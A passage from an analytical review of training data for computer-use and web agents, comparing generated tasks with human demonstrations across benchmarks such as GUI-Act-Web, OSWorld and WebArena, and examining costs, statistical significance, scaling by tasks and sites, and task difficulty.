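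The last three tests are public benchmarks that compare the agent's next action with a recorded one. A step succeeds if the agent chooses the right type of action and gets the details right, such as where to click. Fan and colleagues describe the result on GUI-Act-Web as better "overall task completion", but Luo and colleagues define the measure as success on single steps, and the two papers report the same scores for GUI-R1-3B. An agent can get most steps right and still complete few tasks, as the early results on Mind2Web showed.

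On these public benchmarks, each agent scores higher once and they tie once. WebFactory-3B's 7.9-point lead on GUI-Act-Web is unlikely to be due to chance, since that benchmark has 1,410 test samples. On OmniAct-Desktop, Fan and colleagues say that WebFactory-3B closely matches GUI-R1-3B, but they don't report GUI-R1-3B's score. Luo and colleagues give it as 78.3%, 4.4 points higher than WebFactory-3B's. With 594 samples, this difference could just about be due to chance. It could also be real, because WebFactory-3B was trained only on websites, while GUI-R1's data included Windows, Linux, macOS and Android.

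The more detailed scores are hard to reconcile. On GUI-Act-Web, WebFactory-3B clicked in the right place less often than GUI-R1-3B (82.1% versus 87.4%) but got more steps right, so it must have done much better on typing, scrolling and other actions. On GUI-Odyssey, WebFactory-3B chose the right type of action more often (66.0% versus 54.8%) and clicked more accurately (48.1% versus 41.5%), yet got no more steps right. Fan and colleagues explain neither result. At least one number in their table must be wrong, because they report that the untrained model chose the right type of action in 54.9% of GUI-Act-Web steps but succeeded in 55.6%, and a step can't succeed with the wrong type of action.

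### How much of GUI-R1's data came from people?

Luo and colleagues trained GUI-R1-3B on 3,000 examples, and emphasize this small number as an advantage of their method. Fan and colleagues describe the model as trained with "large-scale human-annotated data", but both "large-scale" and "human-annotated" are inaccurate.

Luo and colleagues started with about 14 million low-level examples, in which the agent has to find an element or carry out a single explicit instruction, and about 30,000 high-level ones, in which it has to choose the next action toward a larger goal. A 7-billion-parameter model responded to every example ten times, and they discarded any example where the responses were all right or all wrong. This left 140,000 low-level and 1,500 high-level examples. They kept all the high-level ones and a random 1,500 of the low-level ones.

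Much of the low-level material was collected without human annotators. One of its main sources is the training data that Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected for *OS-ATLAS*, an earlier model for operating graphical interfaces. For web pages, a program found the visible clickable elements in each page's HTML and saved their descriptions and positions. For desktop and phone software, other programs clicked through the interfaces and read the accessibility tree. The data contains about 13.6 million elements. Wu and colleagues class about two thirds of them as synthetic, and the rest come from public datasets.

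The high-level examples are more likely to involve people. They come from the collections of instructions and recorded actions that Wu and colleagues used to train their agent, and such collections usually require human annotation. But GPT-4o wrote the instructions for about 22,000 steps from existing recordings, including Mind2Web's, using the screenshots from before and after each action.

A reasonable guess is therefore that people contributed to about half of GUI-R1's 3,000 examples, but Luo and colleagues don't say how many came from each source.

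The amount of data does seem to be similar. Fan and colleagues say they used about as much as GUI-R1 but don't give a number. They do report how often one action followed another in their recordings, and the counts they mention add up to 2,983, so they had at least about 3,000 steps. The comparison is between roughly 3,000 steps from generated tasks on ten sites and GUI-R1's 3,000 examples from many sources, some human and some automatic.

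Two other differences could help WebFactory-3B. Its training steps come from OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a much stronger agent, so it may have benefited from good demonstrations as well as the tasks. It also saw sharper screenshots, up to 1.58 million pixels versus 1.05 million in GUI-R1's standard setting. When Luo and colleagues doubled the number of pixels, their agent learned faster and reached a higher reward, because many buttons and icons are small.

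### The 90 live tasks

WebFactory-3B's largest lead is on live websites, where it completed 53.4% of tasks, compared with 37.0% for GUI-R1-3B. The test has 30 tasks on each of Amazon, Airbnb and Booking. One task is to find a specific pair of Sony headphones on Amazon, open the black version and report the price. Another is to search Airbnb for a stay in Kyoto for two adults on given dates. Fan and colleagues wrote the tasks before testing any agent and confirmed by hand, within 24 hours of the test, that each was still possible.

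However, WebFactory chose the three live sites to match its training sites, which included a replica shop (like Amazon), a short-term rental site (like Airbnb) and a hotel site (like Booking). WebFactory-3B had therefore practised the same kinds of searches, filters and date pickers, while nobody had selected GUI-R1's data with these sites in mind. The test is good evidence that practice on a replica carries over to the real site, but weaker evidence about generated data in general. For that, we would also want tests on live sites of a kind that neither agent had trained on.

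The paper gives 95% confidence intervals for WebFactory-3B (43.0% to 63.5%) and for the untrained model (13.0% to 30.0%), but not for GUI-R1-3B. The same formula puts GUI-R1-3B between about 28% and 47%, which overlaps with WebFactory-3B's interval. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so it is better to test the difference directly. With 45.2% as the average of the two success rates, the calculation is

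*z* = (0.534 − 0.370) / √(2 × 0.452 × 0.548 / 90) ≈ 2.2

WebFactory-3B is probably better on these tasks, because a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the two agents were equally good. The size of its lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 31 points.

This calculation treats each result as one attempt at each of 90 tasks, but the published figures can't have come from single attempts. With 30 tasks per site, one attempt at each can give 53.3% (16 tasks) or 56.7% (17 tasks), but not the 55.7% reported for Amazon. Averaging over a few attempts doesn't explain the figures either, since no average over seven or fewer attempts per task gives the 51.2% reported for Airbnb. Fan and colleagues may have averaged over many attempts or given partial credit, but they mention neither. They calculated their own intervals as though they had 90 single results.

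GPT-4o's scores are also puzzling. On the replica sites it completed 26.7% of the tasks that change something, compared with 68.2% for GUI-R1-3B. On the live sites it completed 39.5%, slightly more than GUI-R1-3B. Neither model had trained on either set of sites, so there is no obvious reason why moving to live sites should raise GPT-4o's score by 13 points and lower GUI-R1-3B's by 31. Until someone explains this, I would put less weight on the live result than I would from its *z* value alone.

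### VeriEnv, Synatra and the Agent Data Protocol

Chae and colleagues compared VeriEnv's generated tasks with two existing collections of training data, neither of which is purely human-made. Synatra consists of demonstrations that a language model constructed from online tutorials. The Agent Data Protocol (ADP) pools many agent datasets in one format, including Mind2Web's human demonstrations and machine-made data such as NNetNav, which comes from agents exploring websites.

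They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and LLaMA-3.2-3B, on each collection. The tests were WebArena-Lite, a selection of WebArena's tasks, and Mind2Web-Online, which uses live sites. They left out the live tasks on which sites blocked the agent, and an LLM judge graded the remaining 220. The percentages correspond to these numbers of completed tasks:

| Training data | WebArena-Lite, Qwen | WebArena-Lite, LLaMA | Mind2Web-Online, Qwen | Mind2Web-Online, LLaMA |
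|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 (7.9%) | 5 (3.0%) | 29 (13.2%) | 25 (11.4%) |
| Synatra | 6 (3.6%) | 10 (6.1%) | 32 (14.6%) | 32 (14.6%) |
| ADP | 10 (6.1%) | 15 (9.1%) | 25 (11.4%) | 53 (24.1%) |
| VeriEnv | 23 (13.9%) | 21 (12.7%) | 45 (20.5%) | 54 (24.6%) |

VeriEnv comes first in every column, but its lead over ADP depends on the model. With Qwen, VeriEnv leads by 13 tasks on one benchmark and 20 on the other, which is unlikely to be chance. With LLaMA, it leads by only six tasks and one task, and either gap could easily be chance.

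Chae and colleagues attribute ADP's good result with LLaMA on Mind2Web-Online to overlap between the benchmark and ADP's data, which includes Mind2Web and similar collections. If so, the near tie makes ADP look better than it is. VeriEnv's sites also come from lists in Mind2Web and its online version, but Chae and colleagues excluded any site that appears in the tests.

ADP's poor result with Qwen probably has little to do with human annotation. According to Chae and colleagues, mixing so many datasets made it harder for the model to reason coherently and write its actions in the expected format. VeriEnv avoids this problem by training each agent on its own successful attempts, which are already in a style the model can produce. The same procedure would work with human-written tasks, and without that comparison we can't rule out that VeriEnv's advantage comes mostly from training agents on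 their own attempts rather than from the generated tasks.

### OpenCUA and EvoCUA

Two larger agents offer another comparison. OpenCUA learned from AgentNet, a collection of computer tasks that people demonstrated. *EvoCUA* (2026) presents an agent that learned from its own attempts at generated tasks with checkers. It completed 56.7% of tasks on OSWorld, which the paper reports as the best result at the time for any open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). EvoCUA scored higher than OpenCUA, but the two agents differ in much more than the origin of their data.

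The base model alone can account for a large gap in scores between agents. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on a newer agent, lists scores on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of tasks in Windows. The 8-billion-parameter version of EvoCUA completed 37.4% of the tasks, and the 32-billion-parameter version completed 56.5%. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer general-purpose model, matched the smaller EvoCUA with 37.5%, despite not having EvoCUA's specialized training.

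Training methods matter just as much. Luo and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on the same 3,000 examples in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, it got 61.7% of steps right on GUI-Act-Web and 27.3% on GUI-Odyssey. With RL, it got 76.3% and 41.3%. RL's lead of 14 to 15 points is about twice WebFactory-3B's lead over GUI-R1-3B on GUI-Act-Web.

EvoCUA attributes the remaining gap between its agent and the best closed models to "the limits of offline learning from synthesized traces alone". In early experiments with online RL, where the agent keeps practising in the environment as it learns, its rewards rose steadily. This limitation concerns learning from recorded attempts, and human recordings could have it too.

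### Using both kinds of data

UI-Mate uses both kinds of data. Most of its pipeline is automatic: language models generate tasks, set up the files and applications, and filter the attempts. But UI-Mate found that automatic attempts skew toward tasks that current agents can already do and environments that are easy to set up. It therefore added recordings of people doing real work in several operating systems, to include unusual tasks and more natural ways of working.

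Human recordings also needed repairs. For instance, the screenshot saved before a click may show the cursor already on the right button, or the button lit up because the cursor is over it. A model trained on this image could learn to click wherever the cursor is, so the developers replaced it with an earlier screenshot from the recording. If a page had not finished loading, they used a later screenshot. They removed a recording only if they couldn't repair it.

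The recordings also contained no reasoning, so a teacher model added an explanation and a description for each step without changing the human's actions. The resulting examples are part human and part generated, like the Mind2Web steps for which GPT-4o wrote instructions.

The 27-billion-parameter version of UI-Mate completed 77.0% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, and 66.2% on WindowsAgentArena, where its base model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed 47.1%. The 19-point gain comes from the whole system, including online RL on generated tasks. The main results in *UI-Mate* include no version trained without the human recordings, so the recordings' contribution is unknown. They may matter most for work that generated tasks tend to leave out, in which case an average score would understate their value.

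### What each kind of data costs

Generated data has a clearer advantage in price, though the published figures pay for different things:

| What the money buys | Cost |
|---|---|
| A VeriEnv replica site with about 50 tasks and their checkers | $3.60 |
| An AgentSynth task with a demonstration | $0.60 |
| A demonstration from the web systems InSTA, Explorer or AgentTrek | $0.27 to $0.55 |
| An OSWorld task made by people | $8.80 to $110 |
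| A task made by people for τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark | $4 to $50 |

VeriEnv costs about 7 cents per task, which includes debugging the site and generating the tasks but not the agent's attempts at them. Of the 136 candidate sites Chae and colleagues describe, 39 never became usable, mostly because of missing startup scripts or failed task generation. If the failed sites cost as much as the successful ones, the total comes to about $5 per usable site.

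The estimates for human work come from Xie and colleagues, who built AgentSynth. They estimate that an OSWorld task takes 4.4 hours of labor and assume wages of $2 to $25 an hour, which explains the wide range. On this basis they call AgentSynth "orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotations". Its price per task is about 180 times lower than OSWorld's at the highest wage and about 15 times lower at the lowest.

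OSWorld is a benchmark, and making a benchmark task takes longer than recording a training demonstration because somebody has to design the task, prepare the files and write a program to check the result. AgentSynth uses an LLM judge instead of a checking program, and the judge's verdicts matched human reviewers' 88% of the time.

A demonstration alone could cost much less. If the task already exists and a person needs ten minutes to do and record it, the demonstration costs about $4.20 at $25 an hour, seven times AgentSynth's price, but only 33 cents at $2 an hour, which is below AgentSynth's price. These illustrative figures leave out recruitment and quality control, but they show that the savings depend heavily on wages and on whether people also have to write the tasks and checkers.

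### What a fair experiment would control

Every comparison above changes something besides the origin of the data. WebFactory comes closest to isolating that factor, because it compares agents with the same base model, nearly the same method and a similar number of examples. But its demonstrations come from a stronger agent, and the data it is compared against comes only partly from humans.

A better experiment would separate the writing of tasks from the demonstrations. People and a language model could each write 1,000 tasks for the same replica sites. People and a strong agent would then each demonstrate both sets, which gives four collections:

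| | People demonstrate | An agent demonstrates |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the tasks** | fully human | human tasks only |
| **A model writes the tasks** | human demonstrations only | fully generated |

Researchers would train the same base model on each collection with the same method, screenshot resolution and set of actions. If changing the source of the tasks made little difference to the results but changing the source of the demonstrations made a large one, the demonstrations would matter more than the tasks. RL needs no demonstrations, so researchers would only need to compare the two sets of tasks, provided that their checkers were equally reliable. Otherwise, agents trained on human-written tasks might do better because those tasks had more careful checkers.

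The two sets may also differ in difficulty, since people may write tasks that are too hard for a small agent to learn from. One solution is to apply Luo and colleagues' filter to both sets, removing tasks that the agent always or never completes. Results without the filter are also worth reporting, because a set that loses most of its tasks to the filter is less useful in practice.

The two kinds of agents should be compared on test tasks from a third source. An agent trained on one model's tasks may do well on test tasks from the same model simply because the style is familiar from training. The same can happen when people following the same instructions write both the training and test tasks. Requests collected from real users would be a fairer test, preferably on sites that no agent was trained on.

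The test would also have to be much larger than 90 tasks. If two agents each complete around half of their tasks, a 90-task test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 21 points between them. Detecting a 5-point difference with the same reliability takes nearly 1,600 tasks, or somewhat fewer if researchers compare the agents task by task. Because a small test can easily miss a large difference, finding no difference doesn't show that two agents match. To conclude that they do, researchers would need to decide in advance how small a difference they consider unimportant.

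One training run per collection isn't enough either. Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues warn in *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* that results in this field often depend on the random seed and on how the model's output is sampled. Two runs on identical data can therefore produce different agents. Several runs per collection would show whether agents trained on human and generated tasks differ more than agents from repeated runs on the same tasks.

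A second version of the experiment should give both sides the same budget instead of the same number of tasks, to show which kind of data is the better purchase for a developer with a fixed budget. With $6,000, the developer could buy 10,000 demonstrations at AgentSynth's price of $0.60 each, or 600 human ones at $10 each. Because there would be so many more of them, generated tasks could produce the better agent even if each one were considerably worse than a human-annotated task.

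## Which matters more: more tasks, more websites or harder tasks?

Developers with a fixed budget can generate more tasks for the sites they already have, build new sites, or make the tasks harder. More tasks and more varied sites both seem to help, and the best balance between them probably depends on the total number of tasks. Harder tasks help only if the agent sometimes completes them. Few experiments change just one of these at a time, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

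### More tasks

In CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues trained two open models on 10,858 of the tasks they generated. They first fine-tuned each model on recordings of successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained it using RL, with the tasks' checkers providing the reward.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | After | WebArena before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 54.5% | 62.1% | 40.8% | 44.5% |
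| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62.2% | 72.6% | 54.0% | 56.0% |

For the smaller model, RL seems to account for the whole gain on OSWorld-Verified, because fine-tuning alone left it at about 53%. The gains on WebArena are only 3.7 and 2.0 points, and if the test used all 812 tasks, differences of up to about 5 points could be due to chance. WebArena is also the harder test of generalization, since none of its sites were among the training applications. The largest runs were each done only once because of their cost, and a second run might have given somewhat different results.

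Wang and colleagues trained the smaller model three times, on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks, with the same starting point and settings. The model trained on 12,000 tasks reached the highest score on OSWorld-Verified and showed no sign of levelling off, while the other two levelled off closer to their starting scores. If the subsets were random, even the smallest had around a dozen tasks for each of CUA-Gym's 110 applications, so the experiment mostly varied the number of tasks rather than the variety of software. For the same number of training steps, a model with fewer tasks repeats each one more often, so the result suggests that new tasks help more than further practice on old ones.

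### More websites

Wang and colleagues' second experiment varied the number of applications. RL would have been too expensive, so they fine-tuned the same model on successful recordings by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tested it on OSWorld-Verified:

| Setting | Applications | Recordings | Recordings per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 3,000 | 300 |
| Mid | 80 | 3,000 | 38 |
| Broad | 80 | 6,000 | 75 |

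In this experiment, adding recordings helped more than adding applications. Going from 10 applications to 80 with the same number of recordings brought a "modest improvement", while doubling the recordings at 80 applications brought a "substantially larger one".

Wang and colleagues give a different impression in the paper's abstract and introduction. They write in the abstract that performance scales "smoothly in both data volume and environment diversity", but they tested only two numbers of applications, and two points can't show whether a trend is smooth. They write in the introduction that going from 10 to 80 applications brings gains "that trajectory volume alone cannot recover". Supporting this would have required a fourth setting, with 10 applications and 6,000 recordings, because without it we don't know whether doubling the data would have helped the 10-application setting just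 as much. They also list environment diversity as an independent way to scale RL, although this experiment didn't use RL.

The experiment may also understate the value of variety. The 80 applications came from CUA-Gym's collection of imitation web apps, while OSWorld-Verified mostly tests desktop software such as spreadsheets and code editors. Another 70 web apps might help more on a test that uses unfamiliar websites.

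Chae and colleagues used such tests for VeriEnv. They trained agents on increasing shares of their copied sites, and scores on WebArena and Mind2Web-Online generally rose with the number of sites. But each site comes with about 50 tasks, so an agent trained on twice as many sites normally gets twice as many tasks. They don't mention keeping the total number of tasks constant, so the improvement could come from the additional tasks, the additional sites, or both.

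WebGym is a better test of variety and uses live sites. When Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from the training set, leaving about 150,000 tasks, the agent's best success rate on unseen websites fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. The agent made only about 36,000 attempts in training, so it had far more tasks than it could use either way. The loss therefore seems to come mainly from the narrower range of subjects. However, with 1,167 test tasks, differences of up to about 4 points could be due to chance, and this loss was only 3.5 points.

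(WebGym's headline number of nearly 300,000 tasks is also less impressive than it sounds, since the agent never attempted most of them. Their main use in these runs was to offer a wide choice.)

New sites also have to differ from each other. When Kar and colleagues had a coding agent invent websites for Weblica, the sites tended to have similar content and look alike. So they assigned each site a random category, such as banking or yoga studios, from a list of 1,160, and a random visual style from a list of 961. Each site also had to exercise a particular skill, such as choosing dates or using a map.

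Their results suggest that the number of sites can be a misleading guide to how useful training data is. They compared training on these invented sites with training on stored copies of real ones, using a sample of 10,000 tasks from each. The stored collection has about one task per site, so its sample would have covered thousands more sites than the invented collection, which had 2,560 sites for training. Yet the agent trained on invented sites completed 39.2% of Online-Mind2Web tasks, compared with 35.3% for the agent trained on stored ones. It also did better on WebTailBench, a set of less common web tasks (33.5% versus 30.2%), but slightly worse on the shopping benchmark DeepShop (34.2% versus 35.8%). One possible reason is that agents can do more on the invented sites, such as filling a cart or editing a profile, which are difficult to reproduce from recorded web traffic.

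### The best mix depends on the budget

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, studied the balance between tasks and applications much more thoroughly, though for a different kind of agent. Their agents don't look at a screen. They send Python code that calls an app's functions, for example to search for a product or place an order. Szot and colleagues generated 64 such apps and 458,752 tasks, then trained 849 models on different selections. They could vary four things:

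- *A*, the number of apps
- *T*, the number of tasks per app
- *S*, the number of different databases for each task
- *D*, the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the task

For the café directory, a higher *S* would mean asking for Cafe A's weekend hours several times, with different hours in the table each time. A higher *D* would mean adding cafés that the agent has to ignore. The total number of training tasks is *A* × *T* × *S*.

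A 9-billion-parameter model trained on 64 to 512 tasks did best when the tasks came from only 8 apps. From about 4,096 tasks, it clearly did best with tasks from all 64 apps. Szot and colleagues suggest that a model with few tasks learns more at first by concentrating on a small set of functions. The best number of databases per task also rose with the number of training tasks, from one for up to about 512 tasks to two for up to 4,096 and four beyond that.

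They summarized the results in a formula for the expected score on a scale from 0 to 1:

*P* = σ(*c*<sub>0</sub> + *c*<sub>A</sub> log<sub>2</sub>(*A* × *S* × *D*)) × σ(*b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>T</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *T*)<sup>ν</sup>

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to the results. The first factor is a ceiling that depends on the variety of apps and data. The second determines how close the model gets to this ceiling as the number of tasks per app grows. If a developer keeps adding tasks to the same few apps, the second factor approaches 1 and the score stops improving. When Szot and colleagues predicted the scores of their largest training runs from the smaller ones, the formula was off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.17 for a formula that used only the total number of tasks.

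The practical benefit of a better mix depended on the size of the model. They compared two ways of spending a budget of 32,768 tasks and tested the models on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks across several apps:

| Training data | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 26.4% | 61.5% |
| 32 apps, 1,024 tasks each, one database per task | 38.4% | 53.0% | 73.8% |
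| 64 apps, 128 tasks each, four databases per task | 45.0% | 56.2% | 74.1% |

The databases in the last row also contained more irrelevant data. The better mix added 6.6 points for the smallest model but only 0.3 for the largest. Training on either mix helped much more than switching from the worse mix to the better one.

The specific numbers probably don't apply to agents that use a screen. A new app gives a tool-calling agent new functions, each with a name and documentation, while a new website also gives a computer-use agent a new layout to navigate. This could make additional sites more valuable for computer-use agents. But these agents also have to learn where to click, and they may need more practice on each site before variety helps. Szot and colleagues caution that the formula may not hold for other ways of generating data or training agents, and they used only fine-tuning on a stronger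 model's recordings.

The general idea that variety matters more at larger budgets is more likely to hold in other settings. It fits CUA-Gym's result reasonably well. Wang and colleagues compared 10 and 80 applications at 3,000 recordings. That size lies between 512 tasks, where using few applications was still best, and 4,096, where using many was best. A modest gain from more applications is about what we would expect at that size, although one comparison is weak support.

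Varying the data may also be the easiest way to add variety to a replica site, because the code can stay the same. For example, CUA-Gym's imitation email program can start with an empty inbox, a set of messages about a project deadline, or a large backlog. But Szot and colleagues' finding about databases still needs to be tested with agents that use a screen.

### Making tasks harder

Fan and colleagues describe three ways to adjust the difficulty of WebFactory's tasks, which are easy to picture with the café directory:

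| What changes | An easy version | A harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and complexity of the data | The site lists 3 cafés | It lists 3,000 |
| Complexity of the interface | The hours are on the café's page | They appear only when the cursor is over a menu |
| Length of the workflow | Find Cafe A's hours | Find the café that is open latest on Sunday and reserve a table there |

Two tasks of the same length can be hard for different reasons. With 3,000 cafés, the agent has to search or filter, while a hidden menu mainly tests whether the agent knows how websites work.

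AgentSynth controls difficulty through length alone, by combining one to six short subtasks into a single request. From the first difficulty level to the sixth, the average demonstration grows from 5 steps to 45, and the average number of programs involved grows from 1.2 to 3.3. Xie and colleagues tested several language models from 2025 on 50 tasks per level. Without supporting software for planning or checking its work, o4-mini completed 18% of the tasks at the first level and 4% at the sixth. GPT-5.1, which had such software, fell from 62% to 14%. People completed 70% of a sample of 20 tasks from the sixth level, so most of those tasks were possible.

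Difficulty rises most over the first three levels. GPT-5.1's success rates at the six levels were 62%, 32%, 20%, 22%, 16% and 14%. If each subtask independently had a 62% chance of success, we would expect 38% at the second level, 24% at the third and only 6% at the sixth. The first few levels roughly match these figures, but the later ones are easier than predicted. Perhaps some subtasks contribute little to the final result, or an agent that can handle the first three can usually handle the rest. Either way, a developer who doubles the number of subtasks from three to six shouldn't expect a much harder task.

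Asking a language model for a hard task is less reliable. Xie and colleagues obtained complete demonstrations for only 11% of the longest tasks they requested this way, and they kept only those tasks. GPT-5.1 completed 48% of the remaining "hard" tasks, compared with 60% of the easy ones. Keeping only tasks that an agent has solved, as many systems do to remove impossible ones, had also removed most of the difficulty, a problem that chaining avoids.

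WebGym instead splits hard tasks into easier ones. GPT-4o lists the facts that a correct answer must contain, and the number of facts serves as the measure of difficulty. One task is to find an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a Chopin Competition prize winner, with details of the pianist and the event. It has nine facts in three groups: two about whether the concert qualifies, three about the pianist and four about the concert. Bai and colleagues get five easier tasks, with three to seven facts each, by leaving out one or two groups. One might ask only about the pianist. These tasks are solvable whenever the original is, which isn't true of a new task that a model makes up. However, more facts don't make a task much longer. Tasks with one to three facts took an average of 7.8 steps, and those with seven or more took 11.9.

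### Why the agent has to succeed sometimes

Many RL methods, including the one in CUA-Gym, score each of several attempts at a task with the formula already given for WildAWM. Researchers call the result the attempt's "advantage":

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − μ) / σ

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the attempt's reward, μ is the average reward in the group, and σ is now the group's standard deviation. Training reinforces attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. For eight attempts with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the advantages are:

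| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

If one of the eight attempts succeeds, μ is 0.125 and σ is 0.33, so the successful attempt gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ 2.65. When all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the numerator is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so programs add a tiny number to it to avoid dividing by zero. The agent learns nothing from the group, although the eight attempts took as much computing time as any others.

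If the agent has a chance *p* of completing a task, the probability that a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures is 1 − *p*<sup>8</sup> − (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>. This is 99% when the agent completes the task half the time, 34% when it does so 5% of the time, and 8% when it does so 1% of the time. At 1%, a developer would have to run about 13 groups on average, or 104 attempts, to get one the agent can learn from. Very easy tasks are just as wasteful, since the probability is also 8% when the agent succeeds 99% of the time.

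Kar and colleagues deal with this by collecting more groups than they need and training only on the mixed ones, though they still have to run the attempts in the groups they discard. Partial credit, which CUA-Gym's checkers can give, also helps with hard tasks because failed attempts can then earn different rewards.

### Random or deliberately hard?

It might seem best, then, to give an agent plenty of hard tasks as long as it can solve some of them. Bai and colleagues tried this in WebGym, where about 80% of the tasks are easy (one to three facts) and only about 3% are hard (seven or more):

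| Training tasks | Best success rate on unseen sites |
|---|---|
| 20% easy, 50% medium, 30% hard | 34.5% |
| Only easy | 36.9% |
| Random sample of all tasks | 38.2% |
| Random sample, with lower step limits | 42.9% |

The mix with more hard tasks did worst. Bai and colleagues think the agent overfitted because there are few hard tasks and it saw the same ones too often. But by the time the scores began to fall, the agent had made about 11,000 attempts at roughly 9,400 hard tasks, which is only slightly more than one per task on average. The hard tasks may still have been too similar, since they come from a narrower range of websites.

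WebGym's training method may be another reason. It trains the agent to imitate its own successful attempts, so even tasks that the agent always completes provide examples. A mix with more hard tasks provides fewer examples because the agent fails more often. A harder mix might work better with an RL method that compares a group of attempts at each task, since the agent would then learn nothing from tasks it always completes.

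The largest improvement came from lowering the step limit rather than from the choice of tasks. Bai and colleagues cut the maximum number of steps from 15, 30 and 45 for easy, medium and hard tasks to 10, 20 and 30, and the success rate rose by 4.7 points. They attribute the gain to the agent no longer learning from attempts that wandered around a site before succeeding. CUA-Gym's agents also learned to shorten their attempts, by 33 to 45%, without any specific reward for it. They began to combine predictable actions, such as opening a menu and choosing an entry, into one step.

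### Choosing tasks to fit the agent's weaknesses

A more flexible approach is to generate practice tasks based on what the agent gets wrong. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) did this for web agents by generating new tasks from the ones the agent had failed, so the tasks change as the agent improves. After training with *WebRL*, Llama-3.1-8B completed 42.4% of WebArena-Lite tasks, up from 4.8%, and GLM-4-9B went from 6.1% to 43%. But these gains come from the complete system, which also includes a trained model that judges attempts and an RL method designed to keep learning stable as the tasks change. We therefore can't tell from these gains how much better the chosen tasks were than the same number of random ones.

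Kang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, identify weaknesses more explicitly. A language model reads the agent's successful and failed attempts and lists skills that the tasks require, such as finding the right record in a database. For each skill, it calculates

gap = (share of failed attempts that lack the skill) − (share of successful attempts that lack it)

counting only attempts at tasks that need the skill. Suppose the agent fails to compare opening hours correctly in 60% of its failed attempts and in 15% of its successful ones. The gap is 45 points, so this is probably a reason for the failures. If the shares were 60% and 55%, the mistake would be just as common, but it would rarely decide the outcome. Kang and colleagues keep skills with a gap of at least 20 points that are missing in at least 10% of all failures. For each one, a language model builds a small practice environment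 in which success depends mainly on that skill. RL then trains a separate set of additional weights per skill, and another small component learns which set to use at each moment.

They tested this on τ²-Bench, where agents handle customer-service requests by calling functions. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the results on its 164 airline and retail tasks were:

| Training | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
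| None | 32.9% |
| RL on the benchmark's own kind of tasks | 37.8% |
| RL in general-purpose generated environments | 38.4% |
| RL on one identified skill | 40.3% |
| RL on four identified skills, combined | 48.2% |

Training on a single skill beat training on the general-purpose environments by only three tasks, which could easily be chance. The full method's lead of 16 tasks is more convincing, but the method also differs in how it stores and combines what the agent has learned. It also drew on the agent's failures in the customer-service environment, while the general-purpose environments were unrelated to the benchmark. To measure the value of targeting alone, Kang and colleagues would have to train the same system on skills chosen at random. The tasks also involve no screen, so the result applies to computer-use agents only by analogy.

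Of these experiments, only *WebGym*'s compares a deliberate selection of web tasks with a random one, and the random one did better. But Bai and colleagues chose their proportions of easy and hard tasks in advance, while *WebRL* and *TRACE* choose tasks based on what the agent gets wrong. Targeted practice could therefore still work better than random practice for web agents.

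## What do generated tasks leave out?

Someone looking for a café might ask an agent to find "somewhere quiet to work near the station". People often make requests like this, but they are unlikely to become training tasks. The model may not generate them, the site description may lack the necessary facts, there may be no program that can check the result, or the task may be beyond current agents.

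The café directory from the earlier sections stores names and opening hours. A model that sees only these will mostly write questions about opening hours, so the request may never come up. If it does, the directory has no data on noise or location, and WebFactory's check that the data contains every field in the task will reject it. Suppose researchers add both (again invented):

| Café | Noise level | Walk from the station |
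|---|---|---|
| Cafe A | 42 decibels | 12 minutes |
| Cafe B | 55 decibels | 3 minutes |
| Cafe C | 48 decibels | 6 minutes |

The request still has no single right answer. Café A is the quietest, Café B is the nearest, and Café C is a reasonable compromise. A model could rewrite the request as "Which café within ten minutes' walk of the station has the lowest noise level?", and a program could then check for Café C. But the user wanted help deciding how far to walk for a quieter café, and the new instruction already sets the limit at ten minutes, so the agent practises only filtering and sorting.

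Researchers could keep the vague version and let an LLM judge grade it. But if the noise levels appeared only in customers' reviews, the agent would have to read dozens of reviews for each café. Many systems keep a task only if an agent has completed it at least once, so they might still discard this one.

### Tasks the model doesn't think of

Ramrakhya and colleagues compared the kinds of tasks AutoPlay generated with those in AndroidWorld and OSWorld, two benchmarks of human-written tasks. They drew up 15 categories for phone tasks and 19 for desktop tasks, such as deleting something, editing a spreadsheet or working across several applications. GPT-4o then assigned each task to every category that applied.

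The phone tasks covered most of the categories, in proportions similar to AndroidWorld's. The desktop tasks covered common activities such as document editing, but AutoPlay struggled to produce tasks that involve several applications, command-line scripts or web searches.

Ramrakhya and colleagues blame their task-guideline prompts, which they consider too uniform for desktop software. The paper's appendix supports this. It has four prompts for phones but only two for desktops, although a table of settings lists four for each. One of the desktop prompts seems to have been written for websites. It lists building blocks for the model to combine, such as adding an item to the cart, filling in a contact form and following a link, but none for running a command or moving data between programs.

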